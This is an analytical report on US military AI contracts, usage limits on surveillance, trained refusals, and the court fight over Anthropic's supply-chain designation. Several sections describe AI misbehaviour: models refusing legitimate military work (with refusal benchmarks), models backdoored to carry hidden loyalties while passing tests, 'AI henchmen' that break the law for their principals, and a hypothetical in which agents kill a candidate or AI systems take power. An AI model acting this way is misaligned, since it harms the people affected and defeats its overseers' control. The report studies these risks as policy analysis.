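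The February wording is weaker. It prohibits unconstrained monitoring "as consistent with these authorities", which are the laws and orders the government already has to follow. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), which also covers a disputed draft term on "minimal refusal rates", concludes that the deal permits any use the government deems legal. That conclusion fits the February language well but gives too little weight to what OpenAI added in March. The article's argument about who decides is stronger, because the government makes the initial judgement on what its own contract allows.

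### An example with purchased location data

Many phone apps record where a phone has been, and data brokers sell the records. Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of these records for a city of a million people. The file identifies each phone by a number instead of its owner's name. The office asks a model to work out where each phone is overnight, match that place to an address list, and write a profile of the likely owner. The profile includes the person's employer, doctor, place of worship and any protests the phone was at.

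A model could do this for all the phones, whereas analysts could only have done it for a few. That is why Dario Amodei told CBS that buying such data wasn't illegal but "was just never useful before the era of AI".

The law is less clear than his remark suggests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data that anyone can buy. Privacy advocates reject that distinction because the records reveal the same movements whether the government demands or buys them.

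If the contract permits any lawful use, the office can go ahead as long as government lawyers accept the agency's view. Rules on how long to keep Americans' data, and for what purpose, would still apply but might not prevent the profiling.

Anthropic's exception would rule out the project, because profiling a million residents is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. If the office bought the records of only ten named people, the exception would probably not apply. The public wording gives no threshold between those two numbers. The Pentagon might also argue that studying last year's records is analysis rather than surveillance, though the effect on the residents would be much the same.

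OpenAI's February terms would probably allow the project. The office could call the monitoring constrained because it deletes the profiles after a fixed period, and it could argue that information sold openly is not private. The terms also require a defined foreign intelligence purpose when intelligence activities handle private information, but the office could use the same argument to avoid that requirement.

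The March additions are much stricter. They prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and expressly cover the purchase of personal data. On their face they go further than Anthropic's exception, because they omit the word "mass". Profiling even ten people would be a breach if the office set out to track them.

The word "intentionally" remains a difficulty. Suppose the office says it is looking for foreign agents in the city and has the model profile every phone to find them. It knows that nearly all the profiles will describe Americans, but says that Americans are not its target. US intelligence law already makes a similar distinction. When an agency targets a foreigner abroad and collects an American's half of the conversation, officials call the collection "incidental". The office's profiling would be a breach if "intentionally" means "knowingly", but might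 not be if it means "for the purpose of". The word "deliberate" is ambiguous in the same way. Excluding the NSA and similar agencies helps, since they are the most likely to have a purpose like the office's. However, OpenAI says the department affirmed this exclusion but does not include it in the clauses it quotes.

The June presidential memorandum would not settle the question either. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it would allow a search that a superior has approved and a lawyer has cleared. If a civilian agency ran the project instead, OpenAI's Pentagon terms would not apply. The GSA clause would protect the agency's data from the contractor, for example by forbidding the contractor to train models on it without authorisation, but it would do little to protect the people the data describes.

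### Detecting a breach

A developer may never learn of a breach of its usage limits on a classified network. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive in a letter to refuse classified work because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

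The GSA clause provides more records. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it requires the model to come with "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and traceability, and with an audit trail that summarises recorded steps such as searches. Contractors must also report their own material violations within 72 hours of learning of them. These provisions help an agency supervise its supplier and staff, but they are less useful to a developer that wants to know whether the agency has broken a limit on use.

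### Interpreting the terms

If the developer does learn of a questionable use, it and the Pentagon may disagree about whether the use breaches the contract. The Pentagon's lawyers will normally have approved the use already, and the developer's lawyers may have to argue without seeing the classified facts. In ordinary federal procurement, a government contracting officer decides a dispute first, and the supplier can then appeal to a specialised board or court. The supplier usually has to keep working until the dispute is resolved. Prototype agreements can set different procedures, and OpenAI did not give The Intercept its full contract, so outsiders cannot tell which would apply.

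The people in the profiles are in a worse position because they are not parties to the contract and generally cannot sue to enforce it. The presidential memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. They could bring a constitutional claim, but would first have to find out that the profiles existed.

### Remedies, and who can use them

The remedy OpenAI mentions is to end the contract. If it runs its own filters as planned, it may be able to stop further use quickly. But termination would not delete the profiles, and the company would lose a large customer. A developer may also hesitate to end a contract over a single doubtful search. A contract could provide for smaller steps, such as suspending one office's access or asking an inspector to review the logs, but OpenAI's published terms do not include any.

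The GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor may owe the costs of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the affected order's value. For national security systems, the White House told agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its AI policy. An agency that needs such a company can grant a waiver for up to a year.

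That policy could penalise a developer for enforcing its limits. It requires agencies to ensure that no company is able to prevent the use of a system on which the military depends, to disable it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, and a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. The two positions are compatible if all three actions are allowed with the government's knowledge and approval. But the sentence can also naturally be read as allowing only modifications on those terms, which would make the positions much harder to reconcile. OpenAI's agreement predates the memorandum, and officials may treat approved filters as part of the system rather than as interference with it.

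### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

In 2025 Microsoft enforced a limit on use against a foreign military customer. That August, the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered a review.

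On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

Microsoft ran the servers but did not read what the customer kept on them. The reviewers used the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, which could show how much storage the ministry used, where it was and which services it paid for, but not whether a particular file held an intercepted call. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. In May, Microsoft had said that an earlier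 review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

The case is encouraging for those who want suppliers to enforce their terms, since Microsoft had a clear rule and could switch off the services without examining any of the calls. But it acted only after insiders had spoken to reporters, and insiders on a classified American network would risk prosecution for doing so. The withdrawal also came too late to cut the unit off from its recordings. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report.

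## Restrictions trained into the model, and misuse by those in charge of it

Microsoft enforced its terms only after journalists had reported the breach, and by then the recordings already existed. A restriction trained into a model applies when someone makes the request, so it doesn't depend on anyone discovering the misuse. It also works on a classified network that the developer cannot monitor.

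### How a trained refusal works

During training, the developer shows the model many requests paired with the desired responses, some of which are refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model's own responses resemble them. The finished model responds to a new request roughly as those examples would suggest, rather than by looking up a rule, so even the developer has to run tests to find out which requests it will decline. The Intercept found, for instance, that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

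A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse legitimate ones, and it can fail to recognize harmful ones. Suppose the analyst in the warehouse example asks how many people are likely to be inside at night and how far the debris from a certain bomb would fly. She needs the answers to judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians, but her question resembles one from somebody planning a massacre, and the model may refuse it. In the example of the purchased location records, matching phones to addresses looks like routine data work, so even a model trained to refuse mass surveillance may well do it.

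A contract term works better in both cases, because lawyers can establish the facts afterwards. OpenAI's March terms, for example, prohibit "deliberate tracking". Whether an office did this depends on its intent, which an investigator might learn from emails the model never received, though somebody has to start the investigation. When a model refuses because of its training, the user has nobody to appeal to, and on a classified network the developer may never hear of a mistaken refusal.

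Even if a department removes a usage policy from its contract, the model it receives may still refuse some requests. A buyer that wants no limits beyond the law therefore has to negotiate over the model as well as the contract. One question in the litigation over Anthropic's exclusion was whether a trained restriction counts as "manipulation" of the product.

### Versions made for governments

Some refusals that make sense for the public get in the way of classified work. A document marked "secret" is probably a leak if it appears in a public chat, but cleared analysts handle such documents routinely. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic built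 the models using feedback from its government customers.

Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Taking the same tests doesn't mean it got the same results, and a model designed to refuse less should score differently on some of the questions. The announcement doesn't include the results or a list of what Claude Gov still refuses.

The company explains much more about its public models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values and limits it wants Claude to follow. Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the company published the 84-page document on 21 January 2026 and names Claude as its main audience. However, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some specialised models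 "don't fully fit this constitution".

The constitution does not name those models. Claude Gov is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic built it for a specialised purpose and offers it only to national security customers, but Anthropic may have had others in mind. It promises to keep evaluating how specialised models can meet the constitution's "core objectives", but does not say which departures it would accept. The constitution is therefore a poor guide to what Claude Gov will refuse.

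The Pentagon has since moved most of its classified work to other suppliers' models, and even less is public about those. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Emil Michael's estimate that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by early September. Michael said that people using Maven, the operational software made by the contractor Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. He is not neutral, since he led the case for excluding Anthropic, and he did not say how often any of the models refused a request.

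One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously complained about the government-tuned models on GenAI.mil. Work that took four hours on government systems took the official 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official was slower on GenAI.mil because it could not connect to their inbox and users could not build agents on it, not because the models refused requests.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

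The most direct evidence of what the Pentagon wants from these models is a contract document that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. The Pentagon and OpenAI both say it is only a draft. The document, numbered P00003, expands OpenAI's 2025 agreement and requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

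On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day. The dispute is over whether the government released the same text that OpenAI accepted.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied this, saying that the company had never agreed to such language and that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the phrase and the department agreed to remove it.

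The government's account changed over several days. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then suggested the document might be a draft, but could not explain why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full account, then stopped answering. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

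The Intercept had asked for only final, signed documents, and the government had marked none of the released papers as drafts. Together with the lawyer's first answer, this is decent evidence that the clause was once in force. But both parties to the contract deny it, and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. The Intercept also has a stake in the matter, because it brought the lawsuit over the documents and is separately suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

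The two denials differ in scope. Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to the phrase. Bliss spoke only of active contracts, and by then the parties had signed a newer version, dated 27 February, so his statement could be true even if the 6 February agreement had contained the phrase. The newer version has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. Releasing the signed P00003 would settle most of the dispute.

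Nobody disputes that the request came from the Pentagon, and Evans himself described the draft as the department's proposal. The meaning of the request is less clear, since the document gives no figure for "minimal" and does not list the requests it covers. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean few refusals of legitimate work, which is what Anthropic advertises for Claude Gov. When Sam Altman announced the classified deal in February, he said OpenAI would build technical safeguards "which the DoW also wanted", according to TheWrap's *Ted Lieu, Emil Michael and More Sound Off on OpenAI's New Agreement*. His remark fits the milder interpretation slightly better, but he was talking about safeguards that make models "behave as they should", so the Pentagon may have wanted to prevent malfunctions rather than limit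 its own requests.

### How often models refuse legitimate military questions

If ordinary models rarely refuse legitimate military requests, there would be little reason to ask for special ones. The measurements differ enormously.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 percent, and rates of softer deflection ranged from 0 to 21.3 percent.

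Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found hardly any refusals when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question is about the limits on an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions, or about nine, even though the researchers counted any response other than A, B or C as a refusal.

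The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Johns and colleagues removed violent material from their questions so that keywords would not trigger refusals, and multiple-choice questions about rules are milder than much of what a soldier needs to ask. Their figure therefore probably understates refusals in operational work. They also tested mainly small or older models. The veterans' questions seem closer to real use, but 98.2 percent is the maximum, reached by one model, and the typical rate can't be inferred from it. Neither figure shows how Claude Gov or OpenAI's classified models behave.

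The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* clustered around important subjects, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of them. Users were much more likely to get a wrong answer about the law than a refusal. The best models answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly, and the weakest 81 percent.

### When the danger is the person in charge

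A model that seldom refuses is equally useful to a commander whether or not the commander's purpose is lawful. In the most extreme case, the person who controls the system wants to use it to take over the state.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall, leak or change sides. In August 1991, for example, commanders of Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of a ruler's soldiers, police, analysts and clerks, and their reluctance would then no longer restrain him.

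The paper describes three ways a small group could reach this position. One is exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The group could be the leaders of an AI company, who have a new model before the public does, or officials with a classified version. Their opponents could not prepare for abilities they did not know about. The paper recommends that developers disclose what their models can do and share strong capabilities with several independent bodies.

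Another route to a seizure of power is AI that is loyal to one person, and this may not require secrecy. The head of an institution could have its AI systems put his orders above the law or the institution's own rules. In an army this would look much like normal discipline, since every chain of command ends with one person. To prevent this, the authors want rules that forbid a model to help with a seizure of power, whoever gives the order, including rules for government versions and a developer's internal models. Anthropic's constitution has an exception for specialised models, so it is uncertain whether its rules would cover these.

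The third is hidden loyalty. An executive, employee or foreign agent with access to the training process could produce a model that secretly serves them but behaves normally in tests. The Pentagon raised a similar fear when it said Anthropic could poison a new version, and such tampering is just as hard to detect when the culprit works for the government. If the model later helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The paper recommends security at the developers and audits for such loyalties by outside specialists.

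This risk depends largely on how many people AI can replace. Current systems could not run a country without the people who guard buildings, repair aircraft and count ballots. But a usurper would need only enough help to seize the main institutions before everyone else could organise, and most of them might then go along with it.

A coup plotter who relied on AI would also have to trust it. A comment under the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who takes power this way cannot easily use humans to control the AI systems at the same time, so if the systems have aims of their own, they could easily take power from him. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but plotters are not always careful, and AI systems taking power could be worse for everyone else than a successful coup.

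### Law-following AI

AI systems that take over work from people who might have refused an order could be designed to refuse it themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should obey their principals (the people or bodies they act for) only within the law. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

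The alternative is an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. A competent henchman obeys most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police do not search his car. It breaks the law when the benefit to the principal outweighs the risk of getting caught.

The idea draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal in *Law-Following AI*, quotes that paper's argument that agency law always assumed agents had their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, a principal could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them. *Law-Following AI* would extend the duty to software by making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. The paper also answers the objection that a tool cannot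 have duties. It argues that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive a murder coming and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

The case for training AI agents to obey the law is strongest in government, because punishment after the fact restrains governments least. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and a president can pardon people who commit federal crimes on his behalf. An official may still worry about prison, disgrace or a congressional hearing, but an AI agent would not by default. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore calls for verifying that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they receive government power.

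*Law-Following AI* illustrates the danger with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing her re-election campaign and would rather face her opponent's running mate. Through an AI adviser, she secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opponent. The agents study his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers. No officer has to agree to the killing, and the agents obey an order that a law-following team would have refused.

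### Who tells the model what is lawful

Palmer's order is murder by anyone's reading of the law. Many disputes about government conduct are harder to judge, such as whether an agency needs a warrant for location data that anyone can buy.

The developer could train its own reading of the law into the model. This would give a company's lawyers great influence over the armed forces, and the reading would go out of date on a network where the model isn't updated for months. The agency could supply the law instead, through standing instructions or a database of approved legal opinions, but then the official the model is meant to restrain would choose the law it applies. Government lawyers sometimes approve conduct that their successors disown. In 2002, the US Justice Department advised that harsh interrogation methods were lawful, and in 2004 it withdrew the main opinion. Until that withdrawal,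 a model that deferred to the department would have had no ground for refusing to assist.

The model could also read statutes and cases itself and predict how a court would rule, an approach discussed by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Earlier, GPT-4 applied a given rule correctly 82.2 percent of the time on that benchmark, but language models recalled the rule correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Predicting a court's ruling is probably harder in national security than elsewhere because few of the disputes reach court. The designers would also have to decide whether the model follows a statute's wording or its purpose. Judges disagree about this, and a single model used across a government would apply one answer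 everywhere.

Some laws do not fit AI systems well. Many offences depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that such concepts do not transfer simply to AI systems. *Law-Following AI* avoids this problem for now by asking whether a human who took the same actions would probably have broken the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also points out that acts which are harmless when people do them can become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a model might profile a whole city while following a law written for a few analysts.

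The best reply is to require less of the model. The proposal gives priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than requiring perfect obedience to every law. It would let an agent act when there is some risk of illegality, and would have it consult human lawyers in hard cases. A model trained to refuse only the clearest crimes, such as killing a political opponent or falsifying an election, would need no theory of statutory interpretation. This would protect reasonably well against a violent coup but rather poorly against surveillance whose legality is disputed. It would also do little against a ruler who first changes the law, for instance by getting a compliant legislature to grant him emergency powers.

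### What happens when the model lacks the facts

A model can judge a request only by the information it receives. If Palmer's adviser had told the agents that the bus was an unmanned target in a test range exercise, or had divided the work so that one agent studied the route and another looked for flaws in the bus's software, each request would have looked like ordinary military work. Even with perfect knowledge of criminal law, an agent could not have recognized the crime if nothing it received showed that a senator was on board.

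People can be deceived in the same way, and armed forces routinely tell staff only what they need to know. But a person who had studied the route would see the crash on the news and might then talk to a colleague or a journalist. Software agents may keep no memory of a finished task, and *Law-Following AI* lists erasable memory among the features that would make AI henchmen attractive to criminals.

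One remedy is to require anyone ordering the gravest acts to give the agent evidence of the target's identity and a record of who authorised the attack. The agent would refuse if either was missing. It could also check the claims against other sources, such as a public campaign schedule. A false record would at least leave evidence for a later investigation. But real operations often begin with incomplete information, so the agent would refuse more lawful orders, and giving it wider access to secret files would create new risks.

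### Whether a commander can rely on it

For a commander, a refusal can be as dangerous as a breakdown. If a system that guides a ship's defence refuses a lawful order because it mistakes it for an unlawful one, there may be no time to argue. An enemy who learned what triggers refusals could try to provoke one. And if every unit uses the same model, they could all face the same mistaken refusal at once, whereas human officers would be unlikely to all make the same error.

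Defenders of the proposal can answer that armies already depend on people who may refuse, since soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. The agent's tolerance for some legal risk would help, because it need not stop at every doubtful case. Testing could show in advance which orders it declines, and a commander could plan around predictable refusals as they would around a weapon's limited range. For actions like intercepting an incoming missile, the designers might use a simpler system that makes no legal judgement and leave that to the people who switch it on. None of this removes the trade-off. *ARMOR 2025* found errors even on multiple-choice questions about written rules, and battlefield decisions are much less clear-cut.

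A commander could keep several models and turn to another when one refuses. Michael favours using several suppliers, but his reason is that the industry's leader changes every month and maybe every week. With several models available, an official with a bad purpose could also take a request to whichever one is most likely to comply. The legal duty would therefore have to apply to all the models in a given role.

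A restriction trained into the model would also have to survive the customer's control of the system, because an agency that holds the weights can retrain the model. *Law-Following AI* suggests that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes role should first have to show that it follows the law, and that technical barriers could keep agents that would break the law for their principals off large computing infrastructure. A cloud company could operate such a barrier on its own servers. On hardware that the government owns and runs, the officials the barrier was meant to stop would control it, unless a court or legislature had the power to send in its own inspectors.

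## When a state excludes a developer that sets limits

Officials who dislike a developer's limits can stop buying from the company instead of retraining its model or looking for one that refuses less. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further with Anthropic. It declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and told defence contractors to keep Claude out of their work for the department. Two federal courts have since ruled on this, with opposite results.

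### From contract talks to exclusion

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting it on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted that the company drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called the tone of their exchange respectful. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and he offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

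According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. This remark became important later. Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations, while the court described it as an offer to permit exceptions. It may have been both, since such an offer is of little use to a commander who cannot reach the company by phone.

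On 24 February Amodei met Secretary Hegseth. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

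At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies like the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this ban covered work with no connection to defence. Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

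The formal steps came afterwards: Michael's risk memorandum is dated 2 March, Hegseth made the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's Chief Information Officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the ban into contractors' contracts.

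Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The first, in California, challenged the two announcements and the designation made under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The second challenged the designation made under section 4713 of title 41, and was filed in the D.C. Circuit because it is the only court Congress allows to review decisions under that law. Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, calls section 4713 rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used to wind down the relationship.

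### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth's threat of compulsion relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them ahead of other work. The California court did not specify a provision in its account of the meeting, but this is the obvious one.

Congress designed the power to settle who gets scarce goods first, and it fits a dispute over terms of use less well. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government could have answered that Commerce may direct otherwise, and that Anthropic had already built Claude Gov and was supplying it to the Pentagon. An order to retrain the model would have been harder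 to defend, because it would have required the company to make something it did not sell. Hegseth chose exclusion instead, so the courts never had to decide these questions.

The threat weakened the Pentagon's case in California. The court reasoned that the department could hardly regard the company as essential to national security on 24 February and as a danger to it three days later. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a customer may have most to fear from a supplier it cannot do without. That fear is a reason to find a second supplier, but it does not explain why the Pentagon would consider forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software.

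### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the heads of other agencies can use it too.

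| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Feared effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a product or its data |
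| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the Act covers |
| Less intrusive measures | Written finding that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute has no requirement of advance notice | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Court | Ordinary federal courts | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

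The government conceded in California that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and did not defend that part of his announcement.

### The California ruling

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, and did not consider it subversion for a company to state its terms openly and refuse to sign others. The government argued that Anthropic's "hostile public statements", and an executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation, showed that the company might turn to sabotage. The court found no explanation of how the statements or the question would lead to sabotage. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic's technology was unusually risky, so its only remaining ground was distrust of the company.

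Section 3252 also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain that finding to Congress. He stated the conclusion, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternative. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The court pointed to existing procurement rules on subcontractors and observed that Michael had not raised the concern in his memorandum.

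The due process question was whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The government generally owes a company advance notice if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal contracts. The California court relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". Urgency can excuse a lack of notice, but the court found no urgency. It also thought notice would have made a difference, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and the government later gave up that claim.

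In its harshest ruling, on free speech, the court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Both posts attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and according to Michael's memorandum, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and had granted the company a top secret clearance during that time. The court found it hard to reconcile a genuine fear of sabotage with officials' continued negotiations with Anthropic after the designation and their later discussions of its newer model, Mythos.

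None of this required the Pentagon to buy Claude. In her preliminary injunction of 26 March, Judge Lin said the department could switch to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). MeriTalk reported that she left it the same freedom when she permanently blocked the designation in August.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. All three judges joined the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain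 Risk" Designation* (2026). One of them, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later dissented.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Most of Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to decline certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a constitution, which changes how the product functions. Katsas considered this manipulation in the plain sense of the word. He called it a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), and wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He read the statute as applying to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

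This let him uphold the exclusion without rejecting the California court's interpretation of section 3252. He accepted that the other court could reasonably find no hostility, which "adversary" and "subvert" imply but "any person" and "manipulate" do not. The change of verb matters more than the change from "adversary" to "any person". A domestic company can also sabotage its customers, so "any person" widens who the law covers without changing the conduct it covers.

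The theory fits the actual dispute only loosely. The limits Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing on classified networks. Under the theory, the restrictions that count as manipulation are those trained into the model, and signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not by itself have removed them.

The majority connected the two through reliability. It said restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The best documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The overseas operation was the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports that Anthropic put in the record. Katsas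 described a disagreement about whether the contract barred this use of Claude, although the California court had found the evidence on that point unclear.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have taken the less intrusive step of ending its contracts without branding the company a threat. The majority answered that termination for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising, and it noted reports that the company's valuation had since risen above $900 billion. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly system-by-system review of Claude's uses. The California court had wanted evidence that someone had considered the alternatives, which is a much stricter test.

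The majority also found no due process violation. Hegseth had determined that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, and section 4713 allows notice to follow the action in such cases. The judges held that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. The process was slow, however. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration on 4 June, three months after the exclusion. The 180-day removal period is also hard to reconcile with the urgency, although the Pentagon could say that it urgently needed to stop new uses of Claude while it phased out existing ones.

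On free speech, the majority decided that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

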